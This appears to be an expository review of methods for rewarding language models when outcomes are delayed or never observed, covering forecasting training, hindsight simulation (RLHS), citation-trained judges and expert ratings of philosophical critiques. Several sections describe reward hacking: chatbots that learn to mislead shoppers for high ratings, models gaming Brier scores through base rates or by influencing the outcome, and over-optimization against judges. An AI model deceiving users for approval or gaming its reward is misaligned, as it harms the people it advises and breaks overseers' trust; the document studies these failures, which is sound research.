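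A single outcome, even when correctly recorded, is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. In the earlier example, the forecaster who said 0.7 was better, but the one who said 0.9 scored better on 70% of occasions. The better forecaster's average lead would reach two standard errors only after about 84 such events. With one US presidential election every four years, that would take 336 years. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same difficulty with elections, where results are noisy and similar cases are rare.

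They suggest training on a market's earlier forecast when there are few similar events and on outcomes when there are many. A market price of 60% is a less noisy label than a plain yes or no, but training only on prices makes it hard for a model to beat the market. An earlier method they describe combined prices and outcomes. If the market price was 60% and the event happened, it counted any forecast between 60% and 75% as correct.

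Recent questions are also a narrow sample of history. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained on economic forecasts from a boom may do badly in a recession. The training questions in *Future-as-Label* cover seven months.

Choosing questions because they have resolved can introduce a further bias. Suppose a developer collects 100 questions asking whether something will happen by December, and 30 of the events will happen, half of them before June. If she keeps only the questions that have resolved by June, she'll have 15, all answered yes, because none can resolve to no until December. To avoid this in their test set, Turtel and colleagues used only questions originally due to close before they collected the data. In *FutureWorld*, an average of 35.65% of questions had no result available when the software checked, and Han and colleagues discarded them. For some, the result was only late,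 but others concerned events that had been postponed or cancelled, so the models may learn too little about delay.

### The result of advice not taken

A forecast about a council vote can turn out right or wrong without changing the vote. But when people act on advice, the developer sees only what followed from the action they took. Mellers and colleagues describe the same problem in foreign policy, where policymakers can't observe what another decision would have led to, so they have to imagine it and fill in the gaps with their favourite theories.

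Suppose 200 accountants ask whether to retrain as nurses. Half are keen and half are reluctant, and these are the shares who would be satisfied five years later:

| | If they retrain | If they stay |
|---|---|---|
| Keen | 80% | 50% |
| Reluctant | 40% | 70% |

If the keen accountants retrain and the reluctant ones stay, the developer will find that 80% of the nurses and 70% of the accountants are satisfied. A reward based on these results would favour recommending nursing, even to the reluctant accountants, whose chance of satisfaction would fall from 70% to 40% if they retrained. The observations are accurate, but the two groups already differed before anyone retrained. The developer never observes the 50% satisfaction rate for keen accountants who stay or the 40% rate for reluctant ones who retrain, because nobody in the table took those paths.

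A randomized experiment could recover the averages. If people were assigned to retrain or not at random, 60% of each group would be satisfied, and a developer who had also recorded how keen each person was would see that retraining helped one half and hurt the other. But few people would let their career be chosen at random, and even this experiment would not show how a particular accountant would have fared on the other path.

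A developer can, however, score predictions about experiments that other people run. Mellers and colleagues describe two six-month forecasting tournaments on whether clinical trials of vaccines and treatments would succeed. A trial compares what happens with and without the treatment, so its result tests a forecaster's prediction about cause and effect. Forecasts of job retraining trials could similarly test a model's estimates of the average effect of advice like the accountant's, where someone has funded such trials.

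Advice can also cause the outcome it predicts. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early-twentieth-century physician who had intuitions about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so infected them. His feedback was prompt and clear, but it confirmed his intuitions only because he had spread the disease himself.

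The Brier score would have rewarded him. Even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of q(1 − q) on an event with probability q, which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.05 at 5%. A model whose words affect the result can therefore improve its score by making the result more predictable. Suppose there is an even chance that the woman in the inheritance quarrel will make up with her sister. If a model tells her that the chance is 5%, she may decide not to call, and the forecast will probably come true. *Future-as-Label* describes its outcomes as independent of the model. This is reasonable for council votes and temperatures in Dallas, but a developer training on the results of personal advice could not assume it.

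### From questions that resolve to questions that never do

Researchers hope that training a model on forecasts will teach it general habits, such as weighing evidence and admitting uncertainty, that also improve its answers to questions whose outcomes will never be known. Some evidence suggests that the skill transfers between kinds of forecast. The model in *Future-as-Label* trained on generated questions and improved on questions that people had written. The models in *FutureWorld* trained on yes-or-no questions and also improved on multiple-choice and numerical ones. The Good Judgment Project's course taught people general methods, such as looking for several comparable cases, and helped them across a wide range of topics.

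All of these tests used questions whose outcomes were later observed. The tournament's questions typically resolved within a year, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, and those in *FutureWorld* resolved the next day. None of the four training experiments tested its models on conceptual questions, personal advice, or forecasts several years ahead.

A model can also improve its Brier score without better judgment, by learning how often questions resolve to no. If 70% of the questions on a site do, a model that always says 30% will score 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%, while knowing nothing about the events. It will also be perfectly calibrated. The main comparisons in the four papers do not include a forecaster that always gives the average for its training questions, so it is hard to tell how much of each gain comes from this.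 The habit would not help with the inheritance quarrel, and it could do harm if the model applied it there.

Kahneman and Klein describe finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments and little on their long-term ones. Success with short-term judgments makes them confident about both, although they may be skilled only at the former. A model rewarded daily for next-day forecasts could become overconfident about long-term ones in the same way, and its good calibration on next-day forecasts would make people more likely to believe its forecasts for the next forty years.

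Developers could test whether forecasting skill carries over from weeks to years. They could take an older model, whose training data end several years ago, train it only on questions from that time that resolved within a month, and then ask it about events that happened five years later. Lee and colleagues note that older models leave more events to test on but are less capable. For questions that never resolve, researchers would need another standard, such as expert ratings or agreement with other forecasts.

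Conceptual questions raise a further difficulty because the value of an answer lies in its argument, while the Brier score depends only on the final probability. In the 2025 experiment, some models trained on outcomes alone began to mix Chinese and English or write fragments of gibberish in their reasoning while still producing usable probabilities. Turtel and colleagues had to add separate penalties for gibberish and missing explanations. A probability of 0.35 is a poor answer to the question of whether a machine with a dead man's memories would be him, and the outcome reward would not have taught the model to write a better one.

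## Long-horizon questions: simulated outcomes and early stand-ins

The accountant who asked about nursing may need five years to find out whether the advice was good, and by then the developer will have replaced the model that gave it. To get a signal sooner, researchers have tried showing the rater a simulated outcome before she rates the advice. They have also tried rewarding the model for a stand-in, an earlier measure that correlates with the real result, such as the number of citations a scientific paper collects.

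### Rating after a simulated outcome

When a customer rates a shop's chatbot at the end of a conversation, she is partly predicting how her purchase will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that the chatbot can earn undeserved reward by influencing that prediction. If it falsely tells her that a television has a certain feature, she expects to like the television and rates the chatbot highly.

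Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) delays the rating of a conversation until the rater has seen a simulated outcome. The user consults the chatbot and decides what to do, and then a world model, which predicts the results of actions, simulates what happens next. The rest of the training is the same as in ordinary RLHF.

Let U(s, z) be the total reward the user can expect if the true situation is s and the conversation has left her in the state of mind z. Immediate and hindsight ratings average this over different probabilities:

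$$V_{\text{immediate}}=\sum_s b(s\mid z)\,U(s,z)\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\sum_s P(s)\,U(s,z)$$

b(s | z) is how likely the user thinks each situation s is, and P(s) is the probability the world model assigns to it. The chatbot's words can change b, which depends on z, but they cannot change P if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The conversation then affects the hindsight value only through what the user goes on to do.

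Liang and colleagues conclude that the method works even when the outcomes come from the AI system's own world model. If that model wrongly predicts that a certain television breaks easily, the television will break just as often in the simulations whatever the chatbot says about it, so lying about its reliability doesn't improve the simulated outcome.

They also prove that a rater who sees enough of what happens will choose almost as if she had seen everything. After N steps, the part she misses is at most a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two outcomes, where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With monthly steps and γ = 0.99, a rater who sees five years of the accountant's new career could still miss up to 54% of that difference. The proof assumes the steps she sees are accurate, so the bound isn't guaranteed for simulated ones.

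### The shopping experiments

In the main experiment, a customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and usually preferred to pay less. She had three options, and only the chatbot could see a table of their features. Her true utility was 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if her purchase lacked the feature. If it had the feature, her utility was the price of the cheapest option with the feature divided by the price she paid.

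No person took part in the training. Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, played the customer and the rater and simulated the outcomes. It compared the service in two shops, either straight after the conversations or after learning whether each purchase met the requirement. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 such comparisons to train smaller Llama models as chatbots. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1:

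| Feedback used in training | Customer's rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. They would have been better off buying nothing. The same pattern appeared when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

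Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, half using each version. Participants asked the chatbot questions, decided whether to buy a product, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
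|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who had only the immediate ratings would have seen no difference between the chatbots. The participants saw pre-written replies in ten shopping scenarios, so the results are weaker evidence about other products than the very small p-values suggest. The study also tested whether the trained models served people well, not whether people give good labels after watching a simulation. A small check on label quality found that Llama-3.1-70B chose the same shop as a majority of people in all ten scenarios, which is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%.

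Hindsight about one purchase also leaves out the purchases the customer didn't make. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and she bought it. Its racks were adjustable, so she had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight. It is a small example of the missing counterfactual described in the previous section. They also trained chatbots with full information about every option, which only a simulator can supply.

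### When the simulator shares the chatbot's error

The chatbot cannot influence the simulation, but it can still influence the user's decision. In an invented example, 55% of accountants who retrain as nurses are satisfied five years later, compared with 65% of those who stay. The simulator has the same rosy picture of nursing as the chatbot and puts the first figure at 75%. Balanced advice leads 40% of users to retrain, and advice that exaggerates the attractions of nursing leads 80% to do so:

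| Advice | Simulated satisfaction | True satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 69% | 61% |
| Exaggerated | 73% | 57% |

Training on the simulated outcomes would teach the chatbot to exaggerate, so the claim in *RLHS* holds only in a narrower form. Misleading the user does not raise the reward if she would have made the same choice anyway, but it does if it steers her towards an option that the simulator overrates. A rater who sees the outcome might penalize the exaggeration, but here the simulated outcomes usually seem to confirm it.

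The simulator also has to stay fixed. If the model being trained also served as the simulator, the reward would favour any change that made the simulated futures look better.

The last row of the shopping results comes closest to testing for a shared error. The chatbot's own model simulated outcomes less accurately than the larger model, but utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, and the reported margins for the two figures overlap. That is encouraging, but the right answer to every shopping question was already in the feature table, so the small model's mistakes were probably about recorded facts rather than how the world works. There is no such table for the accountant's next five years. Liang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, accept that events with many stages may need simulations that adapt to the circumstances.

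### A judge trained on citations

A stand-in uses something that has already happened instead of a simulated outcome. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that could recognize promising research and propose its own. They took 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv up to 2024, paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date, and counted the more cited paper in each pair as the better one. They kept the 720,341 pairs whose citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30%. About 83% of these pairs were in physics.

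The judge, called Scientific Judge, reads two titles and abstracts with their dates, reasons about them, and earns a reward of 1 for choosing the more cited paper. In tests it had to choose correctly with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. These are the results for the largest model in the Qwen3 family that Tong and colleagues trained:

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
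|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, held-out papers | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

On the held-out papers, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, which is too close to the judge's score to tell from 1,000 pairs which is more accurate. The test pairs were also easier than many of the training pairs, because the more cited paper always had at least twice as many citations as the other, and usually at least 32 more. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points when the two papers shared an author or covered very similar topics, so the judge's skill does not come only from recognizing famous authors or fashionable fields.

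Training raised the judge's accuracy on the 2025 papers from 69.6% to 81.4%. This is a real test of prediction, at least for the papers that appeared after the base model's release. But Tong and colleagues collected the citation counts in July 2026, when the 2025 papers were about seven to nineteen months old, so the test shows only that the judge can predict early citations. Tong and colleagues define potential impact as citations over a paper's whole life, and they acknowledge that some influential papers receive few at first.

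### Ideas that nobody carried out

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train an idea generator, Scientific Thinker. It read the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and wrote several follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract. The judge compared every idea with every other, and an idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

To evaluate the generator, they asked GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro which of two ideas would be cited more, and took the majority vote. The larger trained generator beat its untrained version for 81.5% of 200 seed papers, and for 83.0% of another 200 from later in the year. When they trained it against a judge that had never learned from citations, it still won for 73.0% and 70.5%. Most of its advantage therefore came from training against a model's judgments, whether or not that model had learned from citations. The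 citation data added 8.5 points on the first set and 12.5 on the second.

Nobody carried out the ideas, so there were no citation counts to check them against. As support for the method, Tong and colleagues report that the three voting models picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time, but those papers had not been written to score well with a model. The generator was trained on answers to the same question the voters answered, and over-optimization could raise its score with both the judge and the voters without making its ideas more useful.

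*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a model's ratings can stand in for later outcomes. Jiang had a language model write 200 research ideas using only literature from before June 2023, then looked for similar papers from the following 30 months. Each idea was scored by the citations and venue of the best matching paper, or zero if nothing matched. Half of the ideas came from a system that searched the literature, and these averaged 0.297, compared with 0.119 for the rest. A model that rated the ideas scored the two groups almost the same, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas from the system that searched the literature, those the model rated higher for novelty or likely impact tended to have lower outcome scores, with correlations of −0.29 and −0.23.

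These matches are a rough measure. An idea in a crowded field can resemble a famous paper without having anticipated it, and a truly original idea may match nothing, which Jiang calls conformity bias. The model that wrote the ideas may also have trained on some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate, because it had knowledge up to December 2023, six months after the cutoff. Jiang mistakenly describes this gap as a safety margin. Any leak could have helped both groups, so it does not obviously explain why the rater missed the difference between them.

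### What a citation records

A citation shows that an author thought a paper worth mentioning. She may have used its method and found that it worked, in which case her opinion has been tested against an outcome. She may also have read only the abstract, or cited the paper to say that it is wrong. A citation count combines tested and untested opinions, as a thumbs-up count does.

Citation counts become more informative after several years, because researchers have time to abandon methods that fail. Even then, a high count shows that many researchers paid attention to a paper, not that its claims are true. Consistent with this, a judge trained only on citations became better at predicting which papers would attract news coverage and social media posts.

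Another limit is that the judge reads only titles and abstracts, so it often can't tell whether a paper's claims are true. It would have given the OpenAI manuscript with the wrong sign the same verdict before and after someone found the error, unless the abstract changed.

Researchers also disagree about what deserves attention, which a single citation count cannot show. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which seven researchers in quantum algorithms chose between pairs of proposals. Two of them made opposite choices on the same pairs. A judge that gives one verdict for everybody must get one of those two researchers' choices wrong. More citations would not help, because the two may agree on the facts but value different things.

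Their method uses later evidence differently from *RLHS*. A model scores a proposal on six criteria, such as novelty and generality, using only what was known at the time. A teacher model then receives evidence of what happened afterwards, including the finished results, follow-up papers and citations, and rewrites the scoring instructions to correct the first model's errors. A further check rejects any instruction that reveals the outcome of a particular proposal. The first model can then use the improved instructions to judge new proposals without information about their outcomes. Each researcher makes fifteen choices to adjust the scoring to her taste.

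The later evidence here is real, but the reference preferences came from a panel of language models with access to it. With one base model, agreement with the panel was 53.3% when the teacher had no later evidence and 66.7% when it did. All the reported scores are consistent with a test set of 30 pairs, in which case the gain was four pairs. On the researchers' own choices, the full method scored 0.693, but it had already scored 0.680 before any adjustment to individual researchers. Starting from Tong and colleagues' citation-trained judge instead gave 0.644 after the same adjustment.

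### What makes a good stand-in

A stand-in can correlate with the real outcome in past data and still be a bad reward. Suppose 100 accountants start a nursing course, and the developer uses enrolment after one year as a stand-in for satisfaction after five. Seventy are still enrolled after one year. Of those, 56 (80%) end up satisfied, compared with 9 (30%) of the 30 who left, so enrolment looks like an excellent sign of later satisfaction.

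The developer now rewards the model for keeping people enrolled, and the model persuades 20 people who would have left to stay. Six of the 20 would have been satisfied if they had left, but only one of the 20 is satisfied after staying. Enrolment rises from 70 to 90, while the number of satisfied people falls from 65 to 60. Checking the correlation again would not reveal the problem, because 63% of those who stay are satisfied, compared with 30% of those who leave.

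An early stand-in is useful only if advice that improves it also improves the real result. A developer can check this on older cases where both are known, preferably by comparing groups who received different advice. She should also look for easy ways to raise the stand-in without improving the real result. For example, a student's report that the course is going well is easier to influence than an exam set and marked by an outside body. The stand-in also has to cover people who rejected the advice. Enrolment on a nursing course doesn't, because it can't measure how well things are going for those who stayed in accounting.

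Citations only partly satisfy these conditions. They come from other researchers, so the model cannot create them itself, but it can attract more of them by choosing fashionable topics and writing appealing abstracts. Tong and colleagues did not test whether ideas with higher predicted citations lead to better research when carried out.

The choice of stand-in can also determine which system looks best. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) ranks five automatic reviewing methods by how well they match reviewers' scores, citations and acceptance decisions, and the order is different for each measure. On 126 papers, human reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.57 with citations, compared with 0.38 for the best automatic method.

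### One question under four signals

A developer could test the two kinds of advice to accountants by giving balanced advice to some users at random and exaggerated advice to others, then comparing their average results. This would not require her to choose anyone's career, but she would still have to decide whether it is right to knowingly exaggerate to anyone.

The satisfaction rates after five years are the same as before. As a stand-in, the developer asks everyone after one year whether they are content with their choice. Of those who retrained, 58% say yes, compared with 64% of those who stayed. With the sample sizes below, the difference between the groups is about two standard errors. The costs are assumptions.

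| Signal | Delay | Balanced / exaggerated | Needed per group | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | Minutes | 55% / 70% | 80 people | $160, at $1 each |
| Simulated satisfaction | Hours | 69% / 73% | 1,000 runs | $200, at $0.10 each |
| Contentment after one year | 1 year | 61.6% / 59.2% | 3,300 people | $132,000, at $20 each |
| Satisfaction after five years | 5 years | 61% / 57% | 1,200 people | $144,000, at $60 each |

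Immediate approval is the fastest measure and needs the fewest people, but it gives the wrong answer. The simulation is also wrong, and more runs would not correct it. The one-year stand-in favours the right advice, but by a smaller margin than the real result, so it needs more people and saves little money, though it gives an answer four years sooner. The stand-in would fail if, after one year, the nursing students had not yet worked on a ward and were still enjoying their lectures.

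Even the real result is imperfect. Some people will stop answering after a year or two, and if the unhappy ones drop out first, the figures will make nursing look better than it is. The nursing job market may also have changed by the time the developer has her answer.

The simulation is the easiest of these signals to improve. It would favour the balanced advice as long as it predicted lower satisfaction among people who retrain than among people who stay, even if its exact estimates were wrong. Before using it for training, the developer can also score its predictions about people who changed careers ten years ago.

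## Expert ratings of arguments that no outcome will test

Waiting five years, or simulating them, could tell a developer something about the accountant's choice, but neither would settle whether a machine with all of a dead man's memories would be him. Philosophers disagree about conceptual questions like this one, but they often agree on whether a particular argument is good. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues want to use that agreement to measure and improve how models reason about such questions (*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, 2025). The paper is dated September 2025, though they posted it in July 2026.

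### Rating the argument instead of the conclusion

Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that does the most total good, and Bob objects that it breaks down when the amounts of good are infinite. A reader can judge this objection without knowing whether utilitarianism is true. It is sensible if Alice said nothing about infinite cases, but nearly irrelevant if she limited her claim to finite ones. Bob could also object that the theory clashes with common intuitions about sacrificing one person to save several. That objection is more central, but it will always rely on intuition, whereas Bob can make the point about infinity very hard to dispute.

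Cooper and colleagues conclude that raters should see an argument together with the text it answers, and that scoring the argument's qualities separately sometimes helps. They argue that people can judge arguments more easily than conclusions, pointing out that few of philosophy's large debates have ended, yet opponents often accept that the same arguments matter. They also assume that judging arguments well helps people reach better conclusions. Their only support for this is that people usually reach philosophical conclusions by weighing arguments, which doesn't show that the arguments experts rate highest lead to true conclusions.

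### Seven scores for each critique

The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated all but five, and at least 600 have no second rater. A short text and its critique took 5 to 15 minutes, so she probably spent at least 80 hours on the ratings. Each score runs from 0 to 1:

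| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
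| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

A critique's centrality times its strength estimates how much a reader who had found the position convincing should lower her confidence in it. In the rubric's example, a text argues that X has a 50% chance of being true, that Y independently has a 50% chance, and that either would make Z true, so Z has a 75% chance. Refuting X would cut Z to 50%, a fall of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique only halves the reader's confidence in X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6. The rater starts from this product and adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors to get the overall score. An appeal to authority gets a strength of 0, so "most philosophers reject dualism" scores 0 as an objection to dualism.

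One text in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Another objects that the second premise is itself a moral claim, because the argument needs it to mean that whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks people ought to do, they ought to do. Oesterheld, Cooper and Linh Chi Nguyen, in that order, gave these scores:

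| Where the critique finds the "ought" | Centrality | Strength | Correctness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First premise | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0.05 |
| Second premise | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.95 / 1 / 1 |

The first critique fails because the premise only reports a belief, which Aunt Dahlia could hold even if Bertie had no such duty. Both critiques open with almost the same words and reach the same conclusion, so a rater who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have scored them alike. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the first critique an overall score of 0.9.

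To score a model's ratings, Cooper and colleagues mainly use a weighted ranking error. For two critiques of the same text with human overall scores r₁ > r₂, the loss is

$$\text{loss}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the model also ranks the first higher}\\ (r_1-r_2)/2 & \text{if it scores them equally}\\ r_1-r_2 & \text{if it ranks the second higher}\end{cases}$$

The loss is averaged over all pairs of critiques for a text and then over texts. If the human scores for three critiques are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the model gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, it reverses only the first pair. The loss for that pair is 0.4, the gap between the two human scores, and the average over the three pairs is about 0.13. Because the loss depends on the size of this gap, which plain comparisons discard, reversing two nearly equal critiques adds little to it.

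The measure ignores how high the model's scores are. A model that gave the bad critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument 0.9 and the good one 0.95 would have no ranking error. Cooper and colleagues therefore also use a broader measure, a weighted average of the distances between the model's scores and the human ones. This measure multiplies centrality by strength instead of comparing them separately, because raters often split the same judgment differently between the two.

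### How far the raters agreed

Cooper and colleagues tested their own consistency on 52 critiques of 19 texts. Four people rated all 52, and two others rated some of them. Nobody saw anyone else's scores at first. The group then spent seven or eight hours in two meetings, and some more time in writing, discussing the differences. The instructions were to revise a score only for a reason to do with the argument, and never just because others disagreed. These are the results on the broader measure, where lower is better:

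| | Average distance from the group's final scores |
|---|---|
| Individual raters before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual raters after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The comparison slightly favors the human raters, because each rater's own scores count toward the final average and GPT-5's do not. When four people rate a critique, one rater's score is about a third farther from the average of the other three than from the average of all four.

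Much of the early disagreement seems to have come from careless mistakes. Before the discussion, Cooper rechecked most of her scores, which reduced their distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could see the best models' ratings while rechecking, but they seemed to help much less than the rechecking itself. Raters also disagreed because they read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail before counting a position as refuted.

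Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, though one rater could still give 0.4 and another 0.7. Three stayed larger, and in one of these the raters found each other's readings of the text implausible.

Another critique responded to a text which argues that only interference by other people can reduce someone's freedom. It compares a person born without legs with one whose government removes his legs at birth. Both live with the same constraint, so according to the critique, it is odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. Cooper rated the critique 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78 because they found the example more compelling.

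The last was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about whether anyone who proposed such a policy would already have taken that objection into account.

### What agreement among a few raters proves

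Suppose a rater's score for a critique is the sum of its true quality q, an error s that all the raters share, and an error e of her own. The difference between two raters' scores is then

$$(q+s+e_1)-(q+s+e_2)=e_1-e_2$$

An error that all raters share cancels out when their scores are compared, so no test of agreement can measure it. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 and shared errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, two raters will typically differ by about 0.07, while the average of four will typically be wrong by about 0.2. Rechecking and discussing scores can remove individual errors, but discussion can also spread one persuasive rater's mistake to the others.

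There is reason to expect these raters to make the same errors. Four of the six wrote the paper, and the other two appear in its acknowledgements for helpful discussions. All six worked from versions of the same rubric. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. In the example above, a defender of the argument could say that "all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true" is a claim about one woman's reliability, much as "everything in this almanac is true" is a claim about an almanac's, and not a moral claim. The three raters may have a good answer, but their unanimous score of 1 for strength does not show that a specialist who defends such arguments would agree.

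Raters agreed closely on the strength of one critique in the test set, even though some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it. This is the strongest evidence that raters don't agree merely because they are like-minded, but it comes from only one critique. Researchers could repeat the test deliberately by recruiting people who reject each other's conclusions, such as physicalists and dualists about the mind, and comparing the two camps' ratings of the same critiques. If physicalists rated objections to physicalism 0.3 lower than dualists did, the ratings would partly reflect what the raters already believed.

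### A judge trained on the ratings

The project's follow-up, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), used the ratings to train Qwen 3.6-27B. The model reads a text and a critique and answers with one digit from 0 to 9. The researchers average the digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each, which gives a fine-grained score without sampling several answers. The training target is a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. If they had trained only on the average, the model could have matched a rating of 0.5 by putting half its probability on the lowest digit and half on the highest. The method doesn't need written reasons from the experts, who had supplied few.

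The researchers divided the data into training and test critiques in five different ways. The trained judge had a lower ranking error than the untrained model every time, and it closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. Most of the improvement was on bad critiques. On one of the five test sets, these were the results for critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

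| Author of the weak critique | Number | Untrained model's average score | Untrained model: share scored 0.9 or more | Trained model: share scored 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

A model that had only learned to avoid high scores would also show zeros in the last column. The lower ranking error is better evidence because it depends only on the order of the scores. The 29% may also overstate how often the untrained model would overrate a typical model-written critique, because Cooper and colleagues chose critiques that had misled or divided earlier judges.

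The judge might also have learned to recognize machine-written prose. That shortcut would work well in this dataset because model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones written by project members are almost always strong. To check, the researchers tested the judge on reworded critiques. It kept its advantage over the untrained model and scored the reworded critiques nearly the same as the originals. This rules out reliance on exact wording, but not on cues that survive rewording, such as the number of separate points in a critique.

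Translation into Mandarin gave a less clear result, with the trained judge doing worse than the untrained model on two of the five test sets. The researchers suspected that they had stopped training too early, so on one set they continued for twelve passes through the data instead of three:

| Ranking error | Untrained | Three passes | Twelve passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
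| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

In the longer run, training on ratings of only 262 critiques halved the error. However, this result comes from a single test set, and a lower error only means that the judge agrees more closely with the expert whose ratings it was trained on.

Newer models have already done better than those in the original paper. GPT-5, the best model Cooper and colleagues tested in 2025, had a ranking error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.050 in the follow-up's small preliminary evaluation, which used a different set of critiques, so the two scores are only roughly comparable. Reasoning before answering made little difference for the 2025 models, but it reduced Opus 4.8's error from 0.065 to 0.050. The researchers had to estimate the 0.065 figure by a rougher method.

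The researchers have not yet trained a model to write arguments that the judge scores highly. They call this the natural next step and expect reward hacking to be a major problem. The judge overrated none of the 58 critiques, but the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. At a rate of just 1%, a model that writes 100 weak critiques has a 63% chance of producing at least one that the judge overrates, and reinforcement learning would then make critiques like it more common. Scientific Thinker, the idea generator from the previous section, was trained against a judge in this way, but nobody carried out its ideas.

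### Written feedback when experts are scarce

One response to reward hacking is to go back to the expert during training. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, train a model against a proxy for the expert and stop when the expert's scores begin to fall. They then collect new written feedback on the model's current answers, use it to update the proxy, and resume training. The new feedback matters because training changes the model's answers, and the proxy may have learned nothing about the new kind.

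In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment in an alignment research project, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. A copy of the model being trained served as the proxy.

In the simplest version, the proxy graded with a rubric based on the expert's comments on ten outputs. After every 50 training steps, the expert checked about 100 new outputs, and training stopped if the average score had fallen significantly. Ye and Benton monitored this version closely because they found over-optimization hard to reverse. In the other version, they fine-tuned the proxy to reproduce the expert's written assessments. That proxy was more robust, so they simply updated it every few hundred steps.

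For comparison, they also trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments. This raised the expert's score by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and by 18 for the research plans. The table shows how much of that gain each cheaper method recovered:

| Task | How the proxy used the expert | Gain recovered | Expert assessments, compared with direct training |
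|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Not at all, except to decide when to stop | 8% | not stated |
| Stories | Rubrics | up to 35% | about 1/50 |
| Stories | Fine-tuning on less feedback | about 80% | as few as 1/20 |
| Stories | Fine-tuning on more feedback | 100% | about 1/3 |
| Research plans | Not at all, except to decide when to stop | 39% | not stated |
| Research plans | Rubrics | about 35% | about 1/30 |
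| Research plans | Fine-tuning | 100% | about 1/10 |

Rubrics helped the story writer, but on the research plans the proxy did as well without them. Fine-tuning worked on both tasks. The reduction in assessments is large, but a tenth of 100,000 is still 10,000. At ten minutes each, they would take one person about 1,670 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

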